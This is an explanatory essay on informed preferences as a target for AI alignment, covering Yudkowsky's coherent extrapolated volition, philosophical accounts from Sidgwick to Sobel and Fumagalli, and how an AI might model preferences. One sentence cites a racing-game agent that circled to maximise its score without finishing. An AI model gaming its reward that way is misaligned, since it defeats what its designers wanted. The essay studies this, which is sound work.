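# Informed preferences as a target for AI: how much information they need, and whether superintelligent full information makes sense

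## What is the difference between what people ask for and what they would want if informed?

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had better information and reasoned without error. Economists and moral philosophers have long used the idea to explain how someone can want a thing that is bad for them. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, informed preferences are a possible target for a very capable AI, because people's literal requests are a poor guide wherever people are mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists them as a candidate alongside instructions, intentions and several others.

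The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the problem with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond. One of the boxes, A or B, contains one, and Fred guesses A and asks for it. His helper knows that the diamond is in B. If the helper hands over A, Fred gets exactly what he asked for, and yet something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky offers four ways to put it:

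- Fred is disappointed when he opens A, and would have been happier opening B.
- Anyone who knows the facts can predict that Fred will look back and wish he had chosen B.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named A only because he guessed that it fitted the description.
- If Fred had known the answer to one simple question of fact, he would have chosen B.

For Fred these come to the same thing, but they can differ. Suppose A held a convincing piece of glass and Fred never found out. He would feel no disappointment or regret, so neither his happiness nor his hindsight would show that anything was wrong. He still would not have the diamond, and he would still have chosen B had he known. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), argued that people do care about this difference, since they want actual love and success and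 would not settle for an illusion, even one they could never detect. Under the informed-preference proposal, too, what matters is what Fred wanted and would have chosen, and his later feelings are at most a sign that something went wrong.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. A final preference is for something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental preference is for something wanted as a means. Fred's preference for box A over box B is instrumental, since he doesn't care about the boxes themselves. His preference for having the diamond may be final, or may itself be instrumental if he plans to sell it. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A.

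Harsanyi gives a medical example. Ron has a bad case of pneumonia, for which drug A is the best treatment. He asks for drug B because he believes it is better, though it would do very little against his type of pneumonia. Ron's actual preference is for B but his informed preference is for A, so Harsanyi calls the actual preference mistaken. Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe an informed preference the way they can observe a choice. It is a theoretical construct that an economist or a machine has to work out.

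In both cases the mistake is in an instrumental preference, and a single fact corrects it. Informed preferences are harder to determine when thousands of facts bear on the choice, or when learning them might change what the person wants for its own sake.

Knowing Fred's volition also doesn't determine how to help him. Yudkowsky's helper could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes for him to see, hand him B, destroy A, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake so that he takes more care next time. Several of these would get Fred his diamond but leave him as ignorant as before, so an AI could satisfy a person's informed preference without informing them.

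### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want after several improvements, where the improved wishes agree. We would know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is. We would have "thought faster", which also covers thinking smarter. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week, see a much simpler method and prefer it. We would be "more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. We would also have "grown up farther together", because people who made all their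 decisions alone in a padded cell would miss what they might have learned from one another. Further clauses let people's own wishes govern how the extrapolation runs and how the AI interprets it, and Yudkowsky adds rough measures of how unpredictable, self-contradictory or hard to explain an extrapolated wish is. He meant CEV as a starting point from which humanity could choose something better.

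The informed-preference proposal mainly keeps the idea of people knowing more. It also keeps a little of the idea of thinking faster, because facts do not help a person who draws the wrong conclusions from them. It drops the idea of people growing up together and most of the wish to be a better person, and it can describe what Ron would prefer without humanity first agreeing on anything.

The distinction between becoming better informed and becoming the person one wished to be is not perfectly sharp, because some knowledge is self-knowledge. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a wiki page that sets out Yudkowsky's later view, gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they are acting from goodness of heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green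 shoes, and would change their mind. Information would cause the change, but the result looks a lot like becoming the person they wished to be.

It is debatable how much the smaller proposal gains. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI to human aspirations, criticises CEV as "volitional all the way down". CEV still defines what is correct as what humanity would want, and finding that out means solving the entire extrapolation problem. Informed preferences rest on the same kind of criterion. But they don't assume that extrapolating what is good for humans leads to a single coherent endpoint, an assumption that *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, also avoids.

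### A century of definitions

Philosophers have defined a person's good as what they would desire if informed since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick published *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick started from the view, which he traced to Hobbes, that a person's good is whatever they desire. One counterexample is a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects, but they are "not fore-felt", so they hardly weaken his desire. Sidgwick therefore considered what the man would desire if he foresaw the consequences of getting his wish and imagined them properly. This was still not enough, because some conduct changes what people desire. Someone who could have been something better may live until death as "a contented pig" and never regret it.

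Sidgwick moved the comparison to the present and widened it. On this interpretation, a man's good on the whole is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and imagined them fully. Sidgwick called this interpretation "intelligible and admissible" but leaned towards another, on which a man's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. The first interpretation needs only facts, some of them hypothetical, while the second adds a standard of reason that more information does not supply.

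John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), kept the demand for imagination and applied it to whole plans of life. He defined a person's good as the plan they would settle on after careful reflection, having reviewed "in the light of all the relevant facts" what carrying out each plan would be like (quoted in a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author that compares CEV with this tradition). Rawls called the capacity for this kind of choice deliberative rationality. *Deliberative rationality* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) explains that it applies to the choices that the explicit principles of rational choice leave undecided.

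Harsanyi's 1982 definition, which crazy88 also quotes, equates a person's rational wants with the preferences they would have if they had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". The last condition presumably covers people who have the facts and the logic but are too angry or frightened to use them.

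### From ideal self to ideal advisor

Defining a person's good as whatever their informed self would want can leave out things that are good for them. crazy88 and the co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema and would benefit from looking up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so the definition doesn't count checking them as part of the person's good. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes the related case of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to tackle hard theorems, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

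In *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), a collection that includes his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", the philosopher Peter Railton starts with an actual person, A. He then imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete factual knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than simply what A+ wants.

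His example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear liquids would soon make him feel better, though he would find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. In the same way, the informed moviegoer would want the real one to check the times. Connie Rosati named views of this type ideal advisor theories. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) records that even David Sobel, a leading critic of full-information accounts, granted that asking what the informed self would want for the ordinary self "neatly eschews the implausible identification of interests" between the two.

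But Shemmer points out that this step requires the advisor to have some standard for turning their own tastes into advice. An informed self with a trained palate wants expensive wine, but knows that the real person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. To judge this, the advisor must already have some idea of what is good for the real person, which is what the theory set out to define. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent does not help, because benevolence is the intention to promote someone's good. Railton's wording softens the problem, since A+ imagines being in A's place and takes account of A's existing tastes. But how to weigh Lonnie's dislike of clear liquids against his recovery still depends on what A+ ends up wanting.

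### What "if informed" can mean

If someone tells Fred where the diamond is, he asks for box B. This is the plainest meaning of what he would want if informed, and we can call it *telling*. The real person learns more, and what they then prefer is their informed preference. Because an ordinary person makes the choice, the information is limited to what a human mind can hold. Fumagalli uses "informed preferences" in roughly this sense, for preferences that people can form on the basis of accurate information and considered judgement, and he allows that they may be incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. Telling has the advantage that someone can try it and see what the person chooses.

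*Substitution* changes a model of the person and leaves the real person as they are. Yudkowsky describes it in a comment under the post by crazy88. An AI observes someone and builds a model that predicts their decisions. The person is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water, and an accurate model will predict that they drink it. Suppose the AI can separate the modelled person's final preferences from their world-model, meaning their representation of how things are and what would follow from each action. If the AI replaces that world-model with its own and reruns the decision, the modelled person leaves the bleach alone and goes for water. People do something similar for their friends. In Arbital's example, someone goes to fetch orange juice for a friend, finds only lemonade in the refrigerator, and brings that. The friend has learned nothing when the decision is made, because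 it relies on someone else's model of them. Substitution works only to the extent that a human mind divides into beliefs and wants.

*Enhancement* means imagining the person with a mind that can hold everything relevant. Railton's A+ is one such mind. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes others, humans who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and know themselves perfectly. Fumagalli reserves the term "ideal preferences" for what people would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and regards theories of welfare built on them as untenable. Full information is the limiting case in which the person knows everything that could be relevant to the choice, including what each option would be like to live through. It is hard to see how anyone could have full information without enhancement.

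With two boxes and one missing fact, telling, substitution and enhancement all lead to box B, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. Their differences are clearer with a harder question. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Telling him would take years of education, and Yudkowsky expects that this would produce different possible versions of Fred, who would write different AIs. Substitution would be quicker, but Fred's decision process has no concepts for most of the facts the AI would add to it. An enhanced Fred could presumably answer at once, but today's Fred might not recognise him.

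If no mind could hold all the relevant facts and still choose, that would be a serious objection to enhancement, but it would not be a reason to avoid telling Ron about his pneumonia.

### Definition or evidence

Suppose an AI has worked out a person's informed preferences. They could matter because they make things good for that person, or because they are evidence of what is good for that person for other reasons.

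*On the limits of idealized values* describes the view that idealised preferences define what is valuable. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, "if and only if, and because" the person would favour it after some idealisation, a procedure that turns them into a hypothetical improved version of themselves. The "because" means that the hypothetical attitude is what makes the thing valuable. Yudkowsky's theory of ethics is a view of this kind. According to Arbital, the word "right", as a given person uses it at a given moment, refers to the result of extrapolating that person's decision process.

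In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational, but he still treats preferences as useful evidence. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, Hausman and Michael McPherson hold that when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

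Railton's view is harder to classify than his reputation as an ideal advisor theorist suggests. Railton writes that facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make it true that he has an interest in drinking clear liquids. That interest explains Lonnie-Plus's advice and does not depend on what Lonnie-Plus wants. On this reading, Lonnie-Plus resembles a very good doctor, whose recommendation is worth following because of what the doctor has noticed about the patient.

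For an AI, using informed preferences as evidence of what is good for a person is less demanding than using them to define it. crazy88 and the co-author argue that a philosopher who defines a person's good needs an unambiguous and plausible answer in all cases, so a single person whose idealised self wants something absurd is a counterexample. They class CEV for an individual as a technique by which an AI could learn what is of value for someone to a reasonable level of accuracy, and such a technique can tolerate some errors. An AI that treated informed preferences as evidence could give them a lot of weight in a case like Ron's, where one missing fact explains the whole mistake, and little weight where the idealisation is long and unreliable. But it would need some other view of what is good for the person to decide when to discount what they would want. Unless the person supplies that view,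 it will come from the AI or the people who built it.

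## Why correct preferences with information, and why stop at information?

Informed preferences appeal to people who think that a person can be wrong about what would be good for them, but that nobody else's idea of the good should replace their own. Harsanyi expressed the second claim as a principle of "preference autonomy", which makes a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate test of what is good for them. Heathwood (2014) quotes this principle in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, along with Railton's related condition that whatever is good for a person must connect with something they would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware".

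It seems odd to say that we have benefited someone by giving them things that don't appeal to them and never will. But Railton's last few words allow for mistakes. Ron asked for drug B only in order to get well, so when a doctor gives him drug A instead, he does better by a standard he already had.

### From instructions to informed preferences

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* arrives at informed preferences by considering simpler targets and finding fault with each. The simplest is for the AI to follow someone's instructions. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

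An AI that followed people's intentions would know what Midas meant by his wish. This is already hard, because the AI would need a good grasp of language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. But a very fast AI would also face many choices on which nobody had formed an intention, and some of the intentions people do form are misinformed or cruel.

Revealed preferences, the ones shown by a person's behaviour, fill some of these gaps. The AI watches what people do, works out what they are aiming at and helps them get it. Gabriel doubts that behaviour is good enough evidence of people's aims. The same behaviour could be the best available choice for many different goals, and everyday choices reveal little about what people would want in rare situations such as emergencies. He also doubts that an AI should defer to the preferences it finds. People choose things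 that harm them because they are ignorant or addicted, or because they care too little about their own future. Some want to control how other people live, or to watch them fail. People who have had few opportunities may have lowered their expectations and so want very little.

Aligning an AI with informed preferences removes mistakes that come from missing facts or bad reasoning, and Gabriel suggests that the preferences that remain may be closer to what people really want. Better information may also help some of the people who have learned to expect little. Someone who asks for a low wage because they think nobody would pay more will ask for more once they learn that some employers would. But people whose ambitions have shrunk to fit their lives might know everything about the alternatives and still not want them.

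An AI that corrects preferences can no longer infer them directly from behaviour. It has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens or filter", and the behaviour doesn't determine which filter is right. When Ron asks for drug B, he may have a false belief about pneumonia, or he may know that A works better but dislike its side effects. The filter should correct a false belief but not a dislike.

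No filter of this kind removes cruelty. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and skill in choosing means are compatible with any end. A man who wants to ruin his neighbour can learn every relevant fact, including exactly how the neighbour will suffer, and still want it just as much, and he will be better at doing it. Harsanyi dealt with this problem by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Fumagalli notes that other theorists resist this because they distinguish what is good for a person from what is moral. Gabriel expects that an AI would also need limits on its actions.

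Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen all held, in different ways, that a rational person also chooses ends worth pursuing. On this view, someone who gives up their health and friendships to count the blades of grass in a field is irrational however well informed they are. Gabriel sets this view aside because people disagree so much about what such rationality requires. He goes on to consider people's objective interests and then moral principles, and he favours principles over informed preferences. Supporters of informed preferences stop at correcting for information, presumably because any further correction needs a view about which ends are good, and the proposal was attractive because it did not need one.

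### Enoch's watch

But correcting preferences with information may also need one. The philosopher David Enoch raised this problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005), and *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out his argument and tries to answer it. Enoch argues against subjectivism, which here means the view that a person's desires make things good for that person.

Enoch compares desires to a watch. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, charging it would be pointless, since the watch would be right even with a dying battery. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's desires with information if there is an independent fact about what is good for them and better-informed desires are a more reliable guide to it. Subjectivists deny that there is any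 such fact, so they seem to have no reason to correct desires with information.

They could go back to actual desires, but Enoch thinks that this gives hopeless answers. Sobel's example is a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. Informed desires give a much better answer about her. Enoch grants this, but says that fitting our judgements about cases is not enough, because philosophers could construct any number of theories that fit them, and he wants to know why this one would be true.

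David Lewis had suggested an answer from everyday practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires we have afterwards. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that value exists independently of us and that imagination helps them find it. But he allows that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value can keep the practice and drop the assumption. This is a large concession, since Sobel lists Lewis, Railton and Bernard Williams among the philosophers who offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

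### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel thinks that subjectivists can do better than this. He gives the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful test would have them clean their palate between flavours and taste each one when they are about equally hungry. It would also vary the order, in case leftover toothpaste spoils the first flavour. The designers can run the test double-blind so that they can't nudge it towards a favourite. These precautions all improve the test by making sure that the taster reacts to what the ice cream is really like, and none of them presupposes a right answer apart from the taster's own reaction.

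So the idealisation does have an independent fact to track, but that fact is about what the options are like, and subjectivists can accept facts of that kind. Sobel adds that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for something other than the actual option. The woman wants the marriage as she imagines it, and nobody can give her that. He thinks this is what people mean when they say they never really wanted something they got.

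Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted a full-information theory to get the answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and someone with particular answers in mind would have chosen a standard that is easier to apply.

Enoch's second argument is that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because only these tie a person's good to the person as they are. Sobel answers that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes.

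Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply, as he explains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The reply does seem right about ice cream, and it shows that an idealisation can have a purpose other than reaching answers somebody had already chosen. But taste is the easiest case to defend, as Sobel acknowledges. Nearly everyone agrees that a person's reaction settles which flavour they like best. It is much less clear that a reaction settles whether to leave a religion, and a person making that decision may care about much more than what each life would be like to live. Sobel's account does allow for facts other than experiences, as it must to distinguish Fred's diamond from a convincing piece of glass.

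A referee for the article raised the more awkward objection that the taster presumably wanted a flavour they would enjoy all along, and only learns from the test which flavour that is. If so, the example supports correcting instrumental preferences, which was never very controversial, but not letting information change what people want for its own sake. Sobel responds that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch thinks that favouring people's final desires over their instrumental ones also needs a justification. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but others can still make the objection.

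The test also involves choices that information about the options doesn't settle. Even if the taster is equally hungry for each flavour, we still have to decide how hungry that taster should be, and a very hungry taster might prefer the richer flavours. We can say that a favourite ice cream depends on the occasion, but it would be harder to say this about a plan of life. The rationale also depends on an accurate forecast being possible, and Sobel concedes that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it can't provide one.

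Still, his argument gives some reason to stop at information. We correct the woman's beliefs about the marriage so that her desire is for the marriage she would actually get. That purpose doesn't justify making her more patient or more generous before we consult her.

### If preferences only track the good

Suppose Enoch is right that idealising makes sense only where there is an independent truth to find, and that there is such a truth about what is good for Ron. Then Ron's informed preference is evidence of that truth, as the reading on a good watch is evidence of the time. An AI with better ways to find the truth would have no special reason to rely on his preference. It could investigate what is good for Ron directly and treat what he would want as one piece of evidence among several, which the others could outweigh.

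A supporter of informed preferences might reply that consulting them is still the safest method, because the AI could be mistaken about the good. This is a sensible reason, but it depends on the AI being unreliable, so it weakens as the AI improves, and the proposal was supposed to matter most for a superintelligent AI.

If Sobel is right, by contrast, the AI may still have relevant knowledge, since it may know far more than Ron about what each option would be like. But once Ron has an accurate picture, his response decides which option is better for him. The AI could at most predict that response, because there is nothing further to measure. How much the AI should defer to people therefore depends partly on an unresolved philosophical dispute about the nature of value.

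Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that, in practice, an AI can only align with somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not there is a truth about value. An AI that tried to pursue the true good would be acting on its own beliefs about the good, or its designers' beliefs. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could all accept, and that this doesn't require anyone to identify the true moral theory. His argument gives good reason for an AI to consult people, but little reason for it to go by what they would want if informed rather than what they believe now.

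### Do actual desires suffice?

Some subjectivists accept half of Enoch's dilemma but deny that actual desires give such bad answers. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) argues that there is no principled basis for moving from people's actual desires to those they would have with full information. According to Heathwood, Murphy also denies that instrumental desires exist, which would mean that Fred desired only the diamond and never box A.

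Heathwood's own example is harder, because the mistaken desire is for something he wants for its own sake. He badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual response is that he would lose the desire if he knew. Heathwood prefers to say that eating the pie is good in itself for him, because he wants it so much, but bad for him overall, because it will make him ill and so frustrate many of his other desires, such as a desire to go on a hike. One advantage of this answer is that it doesn't depend on how he would react to learning of the allergy, since people sometimes go on craving a food they know will make them ill.

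An AI guided by Heathwood's theory would keep him away from the pie, as an AI guided by informed preferences probably would, and both would need the same medical knowledge to do so. The two proposals are more alike than they sound, because an actual-desire theorist has no objection to substitution, in which the AI applies its own world-model to the person's final preferences.

The disagreement is about whether information should also change final preferences. Sobel describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tasted it. Pineapple seems good for that person. But Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who would love caviar if he were informed and had a trained palate. Giving Griffin caviar now would not benefit him, because he lacks that training.

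In a more serious case, a young man is passionate about becoming a philosopher but has a badly mistaken idea of what the work involves, and he gets annoyed with anyone who tries to explain it. If he understood, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist, which doesn't appeal to him at all now. On Sobel's account, activism would be good for him. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked that it can play different roles in a theory. On Dorsey's version, something is good for a person only if they value it as they are now, and idealisation only helps to settle what they count as valuing, so neither career would be good for the young man. A strict actualist would say that philosophy is good for him now because it currently matters to him.

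The strict view has some appeal. It seems paternalistic to treat the young man's enthusiasm as worth nothing, and more so to arrange his life around a career he has no interest in. Not knowing can also be part of what makes an experience good. Someone at the start of a friendship enjoys finding out what the other person is like, and an assessment made with complete knowledge would leave this out. Strict actualists can also criticise misinformed desires, because these often end in disappointment. They would therefore have a reason to help the young man learn about philosophy, but no justification for acting as if he already had.

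For most practical purposes, a person's actual final desires, combined with good predictions, do nearly everything that informed preferences were supposed to do. They work less well for goods the person has never thought of wanting, such as pineapple or activism. A subjectivist can say that pineapple is a means to the tasty food the person already wants, but it is harder to find an existing desire that activism would serve.

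### Do people have informed preferences?

Another reason to stay with actual desires is that informed preferences may not exist. The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that economists who correct people's choices assume each person has an "inner rational agent", which they say psychology does not support. And if informed preferences are merely hypothetical, it is unclear what they have to do with the real person's welfare. Fumagalli defends informed preferences against this objection and four others.

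He replies that we can say when a preference counts as informed without imagining a fully rational agent inside the person. His example is the approach of the economists Bernheim and Rangel, on which one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other while the first is available. If the person's choice varies with features that shouldn't matter, such as how someone presents the options, the approach leaves open which option is better unless there is a demonstrable mistake. To show a mistake, the economist has to show that the person understood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Ron's choice of drug B would count as a mistake if his doctor had already told him the facts, and we could say so without supposing that a fully rational Ron inside him wanted drug A.

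Critics also say that economists can't reliably reconstruct informed preferences, because people's preferences conflict and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. A standard example is how much someone ought to save for old age. Fumagalli answers that people's preferences are rarely too inconsistent to reconstruct. Researchers can ask factual questions to check that people understood a choice, or track their eyes to see whether they looked at all the options. If the seller's framing changes how much a person would pay for something, the result may be a range rather than a single figure. This seems about right for everyday purchases, but a range would be less helpful to an AI when an important decision depends on which figure in the range it uses.

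Two of the objections are about the concept of preference. The first is that theorists disagree over whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind. The second is that preferences should be replaced with more fundamental desires or with measurements of the brain. Fumagalli thinks that different conceptions suit different purposes and that the replacements raise the same problems. For example, a theory based on desires still has to specify whether actual or informed desires count.

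The remaining objection, and the closest to Enoch's, is that nothing becomes good for a person simply because they prefer it, even with proper information. The philosopher Richard Kraut shares this view with Hausman. Fumagalli replies in part that every theory of welfare faces disputed cases, and that many ordinary cases are not in dispute. He also justifies requiring information and consistency by arguing that satisfying preferences that meet these requirements tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". If the payoffs consist in people achieving their own goals, this is the familiar case for correcting instrumental mistakes. If they are payoffs by some other standard of welfare, then informed preferences are useful because they track that standard, just as charging a watch's battery is useful because it helps the watch track the time.

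Fumagalli's defence is strongest for the modest corrections he recommends. He accepts that reconstructing informed preferences usually requires some prior assumptions about what welfare is. His argument falls far short of defending an appeal to what someone would want if they knew everything.

### How much information corrects

Eight cases from the literature on idealised values give a sense of how far information can go in correcting preferences. In each case, a person has an attitude that looks mistaken, and that they would give up in better conditions or already wish they didn't have.

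- **Alfred** wants his puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot, built by mischievous aliens, and has no consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness.
- **Betty** is passionate about a cause. Her feelings come from a desire to impress a friend and fit in, and she would reject them if she knew.
- **Cindy** believes in raising the average level of well-being. If she knew more about the strange implications of this, she would aim to raise the total instead.
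- **Denny** is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the money could be expected to save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it if he imagined those lives vividly.
- **Ernesto** is stuck under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face it, although he would want himself to do it if he could think calmly.
- **Francene** would rather go on holiday to New York than San Francisco, to San Francisco than Los Angeles, and to Los Angeles than New York. She pays to exchange tickets accordingly.
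- **Giovanni** thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two. If he had to give up one of these, he would give up the last.
- **Harriet** has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't.

Only Alfred has made a plain factual mistake. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, but there is no such animal. Learning that one fact would correct his mistake without changing anything he wants for its own sake.

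Betty, Cindy and Denny would all change their minds after learning or imagining something, so an information-only standard can correct their preferences if it counts enough things as information. For Betty, it has to include the origins of her own feelings. Someone else might learn that they had joined a cause to impress a friend and not mind at all. Cindy could in principle have worked out the implications from what she already believed, and a more stubborn person would accept them without changing their mind. Information triggers the change in both cases, but the result depends on how much the person cares about the origins of their feelings, or how much they trust their intuitions when these conflict with a theory.

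Denny already knows the facts, and needs something more like Sobel's accurate picture of what an option is like. But if vividness counts, it should count for both options, so Denny should also imagine years of playing the piano. And Sobel's picture shows what an option would be like as part of one's own life, and children Denny never meets would hardly appear in his. To get him to donate, somebody has to decide that the idealisation should direct his imagination towards other people.

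Suppose Francene has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 for each exchange she prefers. She pays $10 to go to San Francisco instead, another $10 to switch to New York, and another $10 to switch back to Los Angeles. She now has the ticket she started with and $30 less. Pointing this out may well convince her to change her preferences, and Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed them. But the loss doesn't show which preference she should drop. Dropping any one of the three would break the circle, and each option would leave her with a different favourite city.

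The same goes for Giovanni. An error-free reasoner would notice that his three beliefs can't all be true, but couldn't tell from logic alone which is false. Giovanni would give up the claim that the cases are alike, while another person with the same three beliefs might conclude that buying the suit was wrong.

Ernesto and Harriet may have no relevant facts left to learn. A more accurate idea of what cutting off his hand would feel like might make Ernesto even less willing to do it. He needs calm, which Harsanyi's condition about state of mind would supply. Harriet has one desire about her colleague and another about her own desires, and both are fully informed. CEV would favor her wish to be rid of the sadism, but an information-only standard gives no reason to.

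An AI that corrected preferences only with information would therefore correct Alfred's and leave those of at least half of the others much as they were. It could treat Francene's choice of holiday as open and ask her, which seems harmless. If it did the same with Ernesto, he could die. If the AI instead consults the calm Ernesto, or a Harriet who has got rid of her sadism, somebody has to judge which version of the person to trust.

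## How would an AI work out what someone would want if informed?

Substitution, in which an AI reruns a model of someone's decision with its own beliefs in place of theirs, comes closest to a procedure a programmer could write. In his comment under the post that crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky argues that AI designers need more definite instructions than philosophers usually give. He compares the problem to writing a chess program, where a philosophy student advises the programmer to make the program play good moves, meaning wise and well-informed moves that won't turn out to be bad. The advice is true but useless, because the programmer needs a definition a computer can apply, such as that good moves lead to positions that count as wins under the rules. No computer can search every possible game, but a program can approximate the search once the programmer has defined what to search for.

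To work out what someone would want if informed, as in the example of the glass of bleach, an AI would model how the person decides, separate their final preferences from their world-model, replace that world-model with its own, and run the decision again.

Yudkowsky thinks that the first step, modelling human decisions accurately, is straightforward in principle, like playing perfect chess. An AI with unlimited computing power could do it using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He expects most of the difficulty to lie in getting a coherent set of values out of the model, which would be "a highly messy structure".

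### Fred's boxes in numbers

Suppose the diamond is worth 10 to Fred and an empty box is worth 0. He thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the diamond is in box A. We score a box by multiplying the value of the diamond by the chance that the box contains it. The AI knows more about the boxes and thinks there is a 0.95 chance that the diamond is in box B.

| Whose beliefs | Score of box A | Score of box B | Choice |
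|---|---|---|---|
| Fred's | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | A |
| The AI's | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | B |

The diamond is worth 10 in both rows, so both use Fred's values and only the probabilities differ. By its own estimate, the AI has a one in twenty chance of being wrong.

Substitution can give a different answer from what Fred would prefer if the AI told him what it knew. Suppose the AI started with no idea where the diamond was, then saw evidence that was 19 times as likely if the diamond was in B, which raised its probability for B to 0.95. If Fred sees the same evidence, he has to weigh it against his earlier odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. He ends up with odds of 19 to 4 in favour of B, a probability of about 0.83, and asks for B. But if he had started out 96 per cent sure of A, the same evidence would have left him thinking A was slightly more likely. He would still have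 asked for A, while substitution would have given B.

The better answer depends on why Fred was so sure. He may just be stubborn, or he may have watched someone put a diamond in A. If an AI discards his world-model, it loses anything he knows that it doesn't, so it should treat his confidence as evidence before replacing his world-model with its own.

Arriving at the value of 10 also takes some work. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and Yudkowsky notes that a loss is typically about 2 to 2.5 times as painful as an equal gain is pleasant. Experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences like Francene's. The AI would have to convert these reactions into one consistent set of values before it could multiply anything by a probability. This conversion changes the person's preferences before any new information is added.

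### Good's theorem

Fred might wonder why he should care what an informed version of himself would choose. One answer is that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as judged by the person making it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and points out that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version in a note he never published.

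If Fred chooses now, he takes box A and expects 8. Suppose he can look inside both boxes first, at no cost. He thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he will find the diamond in A and a 0.2 chance that he will find it in B. Either way he takes it and gets 10, so by his own estimate perfect information is worth 2. The AI would put it at 9.5, because it expects him to get only 0.5 if he takes A without looking. Both estimates are positive, so Fred and the AI agree that he should look.

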